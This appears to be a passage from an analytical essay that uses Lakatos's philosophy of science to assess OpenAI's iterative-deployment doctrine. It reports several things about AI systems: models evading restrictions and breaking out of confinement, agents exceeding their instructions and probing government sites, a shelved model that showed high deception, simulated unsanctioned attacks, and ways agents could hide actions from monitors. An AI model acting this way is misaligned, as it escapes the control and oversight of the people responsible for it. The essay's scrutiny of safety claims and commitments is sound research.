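For instance, giving up 24 months to gain 6 makes sense only if a later month is worth more than four times as much, or more than eight times if the plan has an even chance of working. Alexander doubted every part of the plan. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, an older company that had thought it was establishing a lead, and rivals had then matched OpenAI's models within months, so nobody had a commanding lead to use up. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study. The plan also needs companies and governments to behave well later, when the temptations will be greater. Soares likewise thought that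 if capabilities stopped advancing, researchers would need years to catch up on understanding existing models.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to the argument from a frightening accident, because OpenAI paused training and asked for tougher laws afterwards. It doesn't show that rapid progress since 2023 has lengthened the time between the warning and the danger. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 allow a small test of the jump theory. If holding back leads to bigger jumps, models released after a pause should improve by more than the earlier trend predicts, and by more than the length of the pause explains.

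Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. But he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He therefore already thinks some forms of holding back are safer, and his dispute with his critics is largely about how much to hold back and when.

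The MIRI piece argues for reversing the burden of proof, so that a company building something that might kill everyone must first show that it won't. It compares OpenAI's principle of "embracing uncertainty" to advertisements by the tobacco industry in 1954 and Mobil in 1997, which stressed how much scientists still didn't know. The comparison is harsh, because those companies were playing down a danger, while OpenAI openly describes one. But OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to continue and learn more, and someone equally uncertain could just as reasonably decide to wait.

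### Can the critics' claim fail?

Many critics of iterative deployment believe that the decisive failure will stay hidden until it is too late to correct. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky defend this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before AI is able to kill everyone, but those ideas have to work on the first try once it can.

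Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't be tested. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer people who say their work will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because companies trained the models to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

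They have found a real weakness, and a simple probability calculation shows how serious it is. Let H be the claim that AI systems have dangerous aims that they mostly hide, and give it a starting probability of 0.5. Suppose a year of good behaviour has probability 0.9 if H is true, because the aims are hidden, and 0.99 if H is false.

| What happens in the year | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|
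| Good behaviour | 0.48 |
| Bad behaviour | 0.91 |

A critic can therefore rationally change their mind only slightly after a good year, but they must change it a little. If bad behaviour is evidence for H, good behaviour must be evidence against it, and ten independent good years would lower the probability of H to 0.28. Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of bad behaviour, including ChatGPT's sycophancy and a model that resorted to blackmail, and say these look just like what their theory predicts. They must then also count an uneventful record as some evidence against that theory.

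Barnett and colleagues argue that all six examples look more human than alien, and that the book's authors didn't foresee how easily developers could make language models behave in a friendly way. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who broadly agreed with the essay added that the critics deserve little credit for predicting that AI would exploit badly designed rewards. Researchers had already seen this in 1998, when a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, learned to ride in circles.

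Other commenters defended the critics. One argued that some dangers follow from the logic of the situation but might not appear, or might be trivial to correct, until systems are very capable. The same commenter complained that when researchers produce an early example in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. Another said that an AI can be dangerous without alien aims if its aims conflict with other people's and it has enough power to pursue them. These are good replies to the charge that the critics have no argument, but they don't address the charge that no record, however good, could change the critics' minds.

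Barnett and colleagues also rely on the continuity assumption. They argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but, like Microsoft, can't take over the world. During that stage, they say, people could see problems and correct them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A commenter replied that early humans were also smarter than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further gain in intelligence quickly changed that. Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how long the middle stage will last, so if it turned out to be short, they could say that developers had failed to use it.

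The Hugging Face attack came eight months after the essay. Critics can cite it as a case of agents breaking out of their confinement and attacking a third party to get what they wanted, while supporters of iteration can cite it as a failure that came to light while the damage was small and that led to stronger safeguards. Neither interpretation required a prediction that could have proved wrong. A critic could make such a prediction by naming an ability, such as evading a developer's monitors, and estimating how often models that have it will misuse it when they appear to be unobserved. If several generations of such models never misused the ability when given the chance in tests they couldn't recognise as tests, the critic would have to lower the probability of hidden aims by an amount stated beforehand.

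## How has OpenAI interpreted its own failures and surprises?

Supporters and critics of iterative deployment can usually interpret an event to suit their views. OpenAI's interpretations matter most because it uses them to decide what to release next. Lakatos asked whether the changes people make after a surprise lead to new predictions that come true. So for each episode we need to know what the doctrine predicted, what happened, what OpenAI changed, and whether anyone then tested a prediction based on that change.

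### Three accounts of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full model because it feared misuse. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI later released a partial version and, months after that, the whole model. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academics thought the fears were overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt.

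OpenAI had not yet formulated the doctrine, so GPT-2 could not contradict it. But the company has since given two accounts of the episode, and a former employee has given a third:

- In 2025 OpenAI wrote that in a discontinuous world, safety lessons come from treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. On this account, GPT-2 is an example of what iterative deployment replaced.
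- In April 2026 Altman called the fear "a misplaced worry" but said that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.
- Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the release, said it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked it for its caution. He said that none of this rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

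The disagreement is partly about words. Staged release means giving one model to more and more people, while iterative deployment usually means releasing a series of stronger models. GPT-2 was clearly a staged release, and Brundage is right that staging follows the same logic as iterative deployment. He was there, so his testimony about motive should count for more than an unsigned company post, although some of his colleagues may have had other reasons. Altman's account is compatible with Brundage's, since a company can learn to release models gradually even from a mistaken worry.

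How OpenAI classifies the GPT-2 release affects what it can learn from it. If the release was an early case of iterative deployment, the policy has included holding a model back for months over a harm nobody had yet seen, and people who ask for that today have a precedent. They are asking for something the company has outgrown if the release belonged to the old way of thinking. Brundage suspected that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would let it keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

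Altman is probably right that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, because people have had far stronger text generators for years. But the lack of obvious harm after its release proves little by itself. Suppose one group of experts in 2019 gave serious misuse a 10% chance, another group gave it 1%, and we thought the two equally likely to be right. If no serious misuse occurs, our confidence in the more worried group should fall only from 50% to 48%. We also know only what followed a staged release, and an immediate full release might have gone differently.

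None of these accounts produced a new prediction, so in Lakatos's terms the episode counts neither for nor against the doctrine. In the same 2026 text, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He could have applied this to GPT-2 by explaining why it illustrated the old approach in 2025 but became the origin of the new one a year later.

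### The pause in July 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. While working on its tasks, it got around OpenAI's restrictions several times, once with effects outside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

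OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

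There is a good case for this conclusion. The doctrine's first claim is that real use brings out failures that tests miss, and here it did. Only a limited group had access, and OpenAI was monitoring them and could stop the model when needed. It also took the steps in a sensible order and tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. If millions of people had received the model on the first day, the same failures could have done far more damage.

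But the people using the model were OpenAI's own employees. A developer that opposed public release could have run the same trial, found the same failures and not released the model. The evidence is about equally likely under either policy, so it doesn't show which is safer. It supports testing a model in realistic conditions before trusting it, which few critics would dispute. OpenAI could draw a broader conclusion because it uses the word "deployment" for both a trial among staff and a public launch.

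The failure of the existing tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods, and better tests might have found the problem. To measure what real use adds, OpenAI could give the next such model to two groups for the same number of weeks. One group would use it for ordinary work, and the other would look for faults in a sealed environment. If the second group found every fault the first did, deployment would have revealed no additional faults.

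OpenAI had not said beforehand what result would count against its conclusion. If the model had behaved well, OpenAI could have said that gradual access had shown the model was ready. If the tests had caught the failures, it could have credited earlier deployments with teaching it what to test for. Even serious harm to outsiders can count as a lesson, and a month later OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". We don't know that the company would have argued this way in each case.

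Some results, such as the same failures recurring after the fix, should certainly have counted against OpenAI. OpenAI did make a testable claim about this when it wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. A day after that post, it made its first public statement about the Hugging Face attack, which had begun nine days before the post. The claim may well have been true, because the attack came from a hacking test rather than from staff using a model for their work. But the post would still have given readers much too favourable an idea of how well OpenAI could contain its models.

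Lakatos would probably have called the episode mildly progressive for OpenAI's testing, because a new prediction came true. The company reported that when a model improved on tests made from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in later use. However, OpenAI gave no figures, and the replayed model did not always attempt the same unwanted action again. The episode neither supports nor weakens the core claim that releasing in steps is safer than holding back.

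### Two training pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in the following months. The first halt followed the Hugging Face attack and included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI described in August. *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. The second halt came in late September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

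OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later, it said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, and gave its account of the resumption on 23 October.

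The pauses could show that the doctrine was working, that OpenAI was revising it, or that OpenAI was setting it aside. Altman said it was working. After the August announcement he wrote on X, as quoted by tbreak, that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy with the announcement but said that the details and follow-through would matter. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release".

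Two documents support Altman's account. Since April 2025 the Preparedness Framework has required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2026 Altman wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some user empowerment for more resilience. So OpenAI did not invent the idea of stopping to explain away the summer's problems.

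But a company can foresee that it might have to stop even if its theory of safety gave no reason to expect the cause. The doctrine implied that failures would appear while systems were still weak, mostly through people using them. In 2026 the most serious ones appeared in very capable models, before release, inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI admitted in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By late September it thought developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, whereas in 2023 it had expected to learn about safety by releasing models.

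OpenAI kept the policy. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses, and Altman was still defending iterative deployment by name in November. The pauses are best described as a revision to the policy. They resemble what Lakatos called an ad hoc₃ change, one that works but does not grow out of the research programme's own ideas. If the pauses reduce the number of incidents, holding back, which the critics recommended, will be partly responsible.

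A defender could answer that stopping for a week or two to fix something is an ordinary part of iterating, and nothing like the years of delay some critics want. That's fair, especially for the September pause, but it's less convincing for OpenAI's largest planned run, which stayed on hold when training on other models restarted in August.

### Did the August repairs hold?

The August changes did lead to a prediction. OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that a single compromised workload or service could not by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet, but in September a research model got limited access.

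This doesn't quite refute the prediction. OpenAI had only "started implementing" some of the new requirements, and a configuration error is different from a compromised service. But the prediction was useful only if OpenAI had put the controls in place and configured them correctly, and these assumptions became prominent only after something had gone wrong. As Duhem argued, a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one.

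OpenAI responded better to the September incident than it had in July. It said it had contained the incident, and before training resumed it tested the suspect assumption directly by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, and OpenAI fixed them. The overhaul also barred models in training from reaching the internet, so if one got online again, that would contradict OpenAI's expectations much more plainly than the September incident did.

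The wider review that followed the July attack also found many failures. By late October, according to Reuters, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In one sense this is the feedback loop working, since the company looked for failures and reported them. But under the doctrine failures are supposed to surface early, and OpenAI found many of these only because it went back and searched after a larger one had become public.

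### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

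This case counts against the doctrine's fourth claim, that lessons from one system hold for the next. OpenAI had been working on the problem of models exceeding their instructions since at least July, yet GPT-6.1 was worse in this respect than its predecessor. A single setback doesn't refute the claim, because progress can be uneven and OpenAI was also changing other things about the model. But if OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 as evidence for the claim, it must also count GPT-6.1's decline as evidence against it.

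The shelving also raises a problem for the first claim. Tests found a serious fault before any customer had used the model, so OpenAI did not need a release to discover it. The company could reply that its tests were good because earlier deployments had taught it what to look for. This is plausible, and OpenAI could support it by showing which of the two tests it had developed from incidents in real use.

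Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for shelving the model, because the decision suggests that the company takes its duty to limit harm seriously. But he objects to a private company making such decisions alone when it has strong financial reasons to release its models. OpenAI shelved Astra 6.1 a day before its annual developer conference, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. He also points out that the model already on sale carried risks. On the day OpenAI confirmed the shelving, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but AISI's researchers still found the behaviour concerning.

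OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on these faults, which allows a fairly clean check of whether it can correct them. If a later version does much better on the same two tests, and outside testers find the same improvement with their own tests, OpenAI will have corrected a fault it identified in advance. If the model improves only on OpenAI's tests, the company may have trained it to pass them.

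### A prediction that came true

The strongest evidence for the doctrine comes from Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. OpenAI described the method in June 2026, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who all work at OpenAI, set out the details the following month in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

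The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, after software has removed information that identifies the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool or producing forbidden sexual content, and the rate of each kind becomes the forecast. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers apply the same grading model to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

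OpenAI tested its forecasting method on four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. For three of them, it made the "forecasts" afterwards. For GPT-5.4, it fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although it had updated its software after the model came out. The table compares the method with two simpler ones. One is to use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other is to assume that nothing will change.

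| What the researchers compared | Deployment Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | right in 12 of 13 cases | difficult prompts: right in 7 of 13 |
| Better estimate of GPT-5.4's rates, forbidden content only | 6 of 9 categories | difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better estimate of GPT-5.4's rates, all categories | 11 of 20 | no change: 9 of 20 |
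| The same, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | no change: 3 of 11 |
| The same, where the rate changed less | 3 of 9 | no change: 6 of 9 |

The 92% accuracy in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* comes from the first row. Random guessing would get at least 12 of 13 cases right only about once in 600 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. But 13 cases are too few to estimate the accuracy precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 99%, and it would be wider if it accounted for several of the cases coming from the same release. Across all tracked categories, accuracy was 84%.

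The figure also leaves out small changes, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be small. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change overall, and the results did not support it. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so assuming no change worked well. But that assumption cannot predict a large change, and Deployment Simulation is more useful when one occurs.

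OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. One forecast, for "calculator hacking", was off by a factor of 21. In this behavior, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2.

OpenAI blamed its large forecasting errors on a mismatch between its simulation and the real product. This explanation is respectable because OpenAI tested it. It ran GPT-5.4 on real users' conversations with GPT-5.4, so that only the environment differed, and most of the large errors remained. OpenAI calculated that with a perfect copy of the environment, its worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. It says it has since fixed part of the mismatch, so its forecasts for later models should avoid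 errors as large as the 21-fold one.

### How much of the doctrine does it support?

Deployment Simulation is the clearest progressive change in OpenAI's record. It quantifies how well lessons from one system hold for the next, and it lets the public see if the company is wrong. The method also depends on earlier releases, because it uses people's conversations with a previous product.

Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Recent release data therefore helps, but old public data is a usable substitute. Both datasets came from people using OpenAI's models, which supports releasing something but is weaker support for releasing it widely. A release to one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would reach 800,000 people a week, who could supply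 over a million conversations fairly quickly.

The method is much less informative about the failures that matter most. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and even at that rate there would be 5,000 bad replies per billion messages. A failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The graders also rely on models writing down their reasoning honestly.

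The main forecasts also didn't cover anything like the long-running agents of July 2026. They covered single replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and excluded business customers, programmers' tools and file attachments. The researchers also built a simulator for coding agents, in which a second model imitates the results of the agent's actions. When the simulator had enough information, a model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. The researchers used the simulator to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-5.5, but for agents they have so far shown only that the simulation is realistic, which is easier than showing that the forecasts come true.

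The paper also warns against reading its results as evidence that the method would survive a "step-change" in what models can do, so the method depends on the continuity assumption. The results confirm that lessons carry over from one chatbot to a similar one, for faults common enough to be counted. This is a real success for iterative deployment, but in the area where critics doubted it least.

### Feyerabend's objection and the public record

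OpenAI's record is therefore mixed, and a supporter can reasonably ask for more time. Paul Feyerabend thought such requests exposed a basic flaw in Lakatos's theory. In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), he argued that standards like these have practical force only if they include a time limit. Without one, supporters of a degenerating programme can always wait a little longer, and nobody can say they should have stopped.

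But if philosophers gave every programme a limit of, say, twenty years to recover, they would sometimes abandon a good one that needed longer, much as chemists gave up too early on Prout's idea about atomic weights. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards sound strict but permit anything.

Lakatos accepted that he could not set a deadline. He replied that he was offering a way to judge how a programme is doing, not advice on when to quit. In his view, it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme in the hope that it recovers, just as it can be rational to play a risky game, but it is irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. He therefore required supporters to admit a poor record, and he wanted the successes and failures of rival programmes kept public. Journals could then refuse a degenerating programme's papers, and foundations could refuse to fund it.

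By this standard, OpenAI may keep relying on iterative deployment after a bad year, provided it keeps an honest record of the results. In some respects it does. It published the July failures, admitted in August that its monitoring had gaps, and let its researchers report a hypothesis that failed. Few companies volunteer as much. But judging whether the July trial or the training pauses were successes or failures would require a forecast written down beforehand, like the one the researchers made for GPT-5.4. The different accounts of GPT-2 show how easily the interpretation of an event can change when nobody settled on one at the time.

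The second half of Lakatos's reply is harder to apply because OpenAI doesn't depend on journals or foundations. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. That would give governments the power Lakatos left to journals and foundations.

Those outsiders would also need a record they could check themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

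## How could the doctrine be restated as commitments that can fail?

Outsiders could judge OpenAI's record much more easily if the company wrote down, before each release, which results would count as failures. It could do this without giving up iterative deployment, because releasing in steps is compatible with almost any standard of success. A commitment that can fail has six parts:

1. A quantity that someone can measure
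2. A threshold for that quantity
3. A deadline
4. A named person or organisation that does the measuring
5. A statement of what they will publish
6. A consequence if the developer misses the threshold

The phrase "tight feedback loop" suggests a quantity, the time it takes to correct a failure, but leaves out the other five parts of a commitment that can fail. Each omission gives the developer a way to deny that it has broken the commitment.

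*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out most of these parts for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help amateurs cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one sets a limit on expected harm, and the developer may not deploy an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds it. After release, testers keep trying to get round the safeguards, and the developer updates its estimate from their results. If the risk is rising towards the limit, the developer has one month to bring it down, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant.

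The deadline also fixes how far ahead the developer has to look. If a correction takes *c* months, the argument works only if:

R(c) < T

where R(c) is a cautious forecast of the risk *c* months from now. A developer that needs three months to repair a safeguard can't rely on a forecast that covers one. Clymer and colleagues also list their assumptions in advance, for example that the testers are more skilled than the amateurs they stand in for, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If something goes wrong, the developer can still blame one of these assumptions, but it will be harder to invent a new one.

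### One failure condition for each term

The table applies the six parts to the four loosely worded terms in OpenAI's case. The thresholds are all invented for illustration, and someone with better data should replace them.

| | Adaptation | Feedback | Stakes | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of 200 randomly chosen hospitals that patch exploited flaws within 14 days | Time from a serious fault's first occurrence to a fix shown to work | Chance that the release causes over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage within a year | Days that outside testers have with the final model |
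| Threshold | At least 90% | 30 days, for nine faults in ten | At most 1 in 10,000 | At least 30, or 60 if the step size is above 2 |
| Deadline | Before a downloadable model matches the new one at hacking | End of each quarter | Two weeks before release | Day of release |
| Who measures | A health regulator | An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs | A panel of outside experts | The testers |
| What they publish | The share, every quarter | Every lag, including those of faults still open | The estimate and the reasoning, without dangerous details | Dates of access, and any requests that OpenAI refused |
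| On failure | Only vetted defenders get the next model's strongest hacking abilities | The next release waits for the overdue fixes | OpenAI strengthens the safeguards and the panel estimates again | The model goes to a limited group first |
| Failure condition | The downloadable model arrives and fewer than 90% of the hospitals patch in time | More than one serious fault in ten goes 30 days without a working fix | OpenAI releases the model with a higher estimate, or with none | OpenAI releases the model widely after less testing |

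A failure would mean something different in each column. If the hospitals miss their threshold, that is evidence against the claim that society uses the time it gets. If OpenAI misses the feedback threshold, the claim that it corrects faults quickly was false for that quarter. But if OpenAI breaks the commitment on stakes or on care, it has only departed from its own policy, and the factual claims could still be true. A disaster after a release that the panel had rated at 1 in 10,000 would be strong evidence that mistakes are not low-stakes, or at least that the panel can't tell when they are.

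The first column does in a sense penalize OpenAI for the slowness of hospitals, and OpenAI might object to that. But OpenAI justifies its releases partly by saying that society will adapt to them. If a particular group isn't adapting, that justification no longer applies to releases that endanger the group, whoever is to blame.

### Is the developer learning?

A developer that learns from its failures should also have fewer of them for a given amount of use. Reliability engineers have tested claims of this kind since the 1960s, when James Duane of General Electric noticed that the failures of machines under development, such as jet engines, followed a regular curve. A common form of it is:

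N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the number of severe incidents so far. The exposure, *t*, is the amount of use so far, which for AI agents might be millions of hours of work. λ sets the scale, and β shows whether things are improving. If β is 1, incidents keep arriving at the same rate. Below 1 the rate is falling, and above 1 it is rising. With counts at two points, a rough estimate is:

β = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(t₂/t₁)

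Suppose a developer has had ten severe incidents by the time exposure reaches 100.

| Incidents by exposure 200 | β | Change in the rate each time exposure doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.68 | falls by 20% |
| 20 | 1 | none |
| 25 | 1.3 | rises by 25% |

Exposure has to be measured by use rather than calendar time, because a growing product can have more incidents each year even while each hour of use becomes safer. With a β of 0.68, a tenfold increase in exposure from 200 to 2,000 would raise the total from 16 severe incidents to about 77, even though the developer would be learning.

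Small counts are also weak evidence. If the rate had never changed, six or fewer of the sixteen incidents would still fall in the second half about 23% of the time. With forty incidents in the first half and 24 in the second, β would again be 0.68, but a drop that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A developer will hopefully never have 64 severe incidents to count, so it would have to include near misses and milder failures.

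A more serious problem is that a developer can count only the incidents that someone detects. Suppose 20 incidents occur in the first half and 12 in the second, so the true β is 0.68. If the developer detects half of the incidents in the first half and all of them in the second, it will record 10 and then 12, which gives a β of 1.14. The developer would appear to be getting worse even though both its models and its monitoring had improved.

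Worse detection can also make a developer appear to be learning when it isn't. Suppose 20 incidents happen in each half, but the share the developer detects falls from 50% to 30% because its models have become harder to monitor. It will record 10 and then 6, the same figures that seemed to show learning. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI and AISI both report that models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. To correct for changes in detection, a developer could plant known violations in its own systems, publish the share its monitors catch, and divide the recorded incidents by that share.

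Stronger models also distort the curve. Engineers normally fit it within one test phase of one design, because a redesign can introduce new faults. OpenAI replaces its models every few months, so a rising β could mean that it has stopped learning, or that it has learned a lot about models it has since replaced. Plotting two kinds of curve would help separate these explanations. A curve for each model would show whether OpenAI repairs faults after release, and a curve across all models would show whether the repairs keep up with new capabilities. The definition of "severe" would have to stay fixed for both, or a developer could flatten the curve by reclassifying incidents.

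### Predictions on file before the release

A developer can also register predictions, which means depositing them with an outsider before the release so that it can't change them afterwards. Deployment Simulation came close to this with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. If the predictions carry probabilities, anyone can score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

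B = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A developer that gives each of ten safeguards a 90% chance of working scores 0.33 if six of them work. It would have scored 0.25 by giving each a 50% chance. A developer that expresses great confidence before a release therefore scores worse when several safeguards fail, even if it claims modest expectations afterward.

The most useful forecast for testing the doctrine would be the number of new kinds of serious fault, missed by OpenAI's tests, that people will find in the first three months of use. If real use reveals failures that tests miss, the number should be above zero. If it were zero for release after release, OpenAI would be learning little from wide release that it hadn't learned in testing. If the number were well above the forecast and the faults did serious damage, that would count against the claim that failures appear while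 the harm is small.

Pachocki's forecast of "transformative" capabilities at a perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 is almost a registered prediction because it gives a number and a public date, but almost any new ability could count as transformative. The same post, as overfeed.news summarises it, suggests that "we could conceivably see" another avalanche of advances in basic training as soon as 2027, which no outcome in 2027 could contradict. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI could make such a prediction by naming five tasks that no model can do today and giving the chance that a model at 0.70 will manage each.

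### Error budgets

Unlike a prediction, an error budget limits how much failure a developer will tolerate. Google's engineers popularised the idea for running large online services. For example, if a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time, its budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team can launch new features until it has used up the budget. It then stops launching and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

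The idea suits iterative deployment because it accepts that releases will cause some failures and sets in advance how many are too many. A developer could also apply it before a launch. For example, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce more disallowed sexual content than its predecessor. If OpenAI had set a budget equal to the predecessor's rate, its forecast would have exceeded that budget. OpenAI would then have had to fix the problem or publicly argue for a bigger budget.

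Error budgets have two weaknesses. A team that will lose its launch for reporting a fault has a reason not to report it, so someone outside the team should count the faults. And a budget makes sense only for harms that people can recover from, because a developer should not allow itself any catastrophes.

### How far do existing commitments go?

OpenAI's most precise commitment on detection is in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). It describes monitors that check a model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff must then pause the activity within another 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false, so an agent could run for an hour before anyone stops it.

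That is a definite threshold with a deadline, but the time is counted only from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity. Suppose agents break the rules 100 times in a quarter, and the monitors detect 60 violations and raise an alert within 20 minutes each time. OpenAI would meet its target every time, even though 40 violations went unnoticed. OpenAI did not say what share of violations its monitors catch. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning, which research has shown is not always an accurate guide to their goals. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in that reasoning.

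Outsiders can't check the alert times either. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that commenters asked what evidence the public would see that OpenAI had finished strengthening its systems. Some wondered whether laboratories would start describing disappointing training runs as safety pauses, since outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. A commitment made in advance would help. If OpenAI had said in June which alert would stop training, people could have checked in August whether that alert had occurred.

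*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, is easier to audit. According to 日本時事新聞, it divides safeguards into stages for research, internal use and public release. Its 35-second limit for stopping a research model gives a quantity to measure and a threshold. Surprise drills run by an outsider would supply most of what else a testable commitment needs, if OpenAI published every result, including slow stops.

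OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four organisations would send staff: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developers, Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave.

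Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
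- If a model did reason about subversion, monitors would be able to detect the reasoning.

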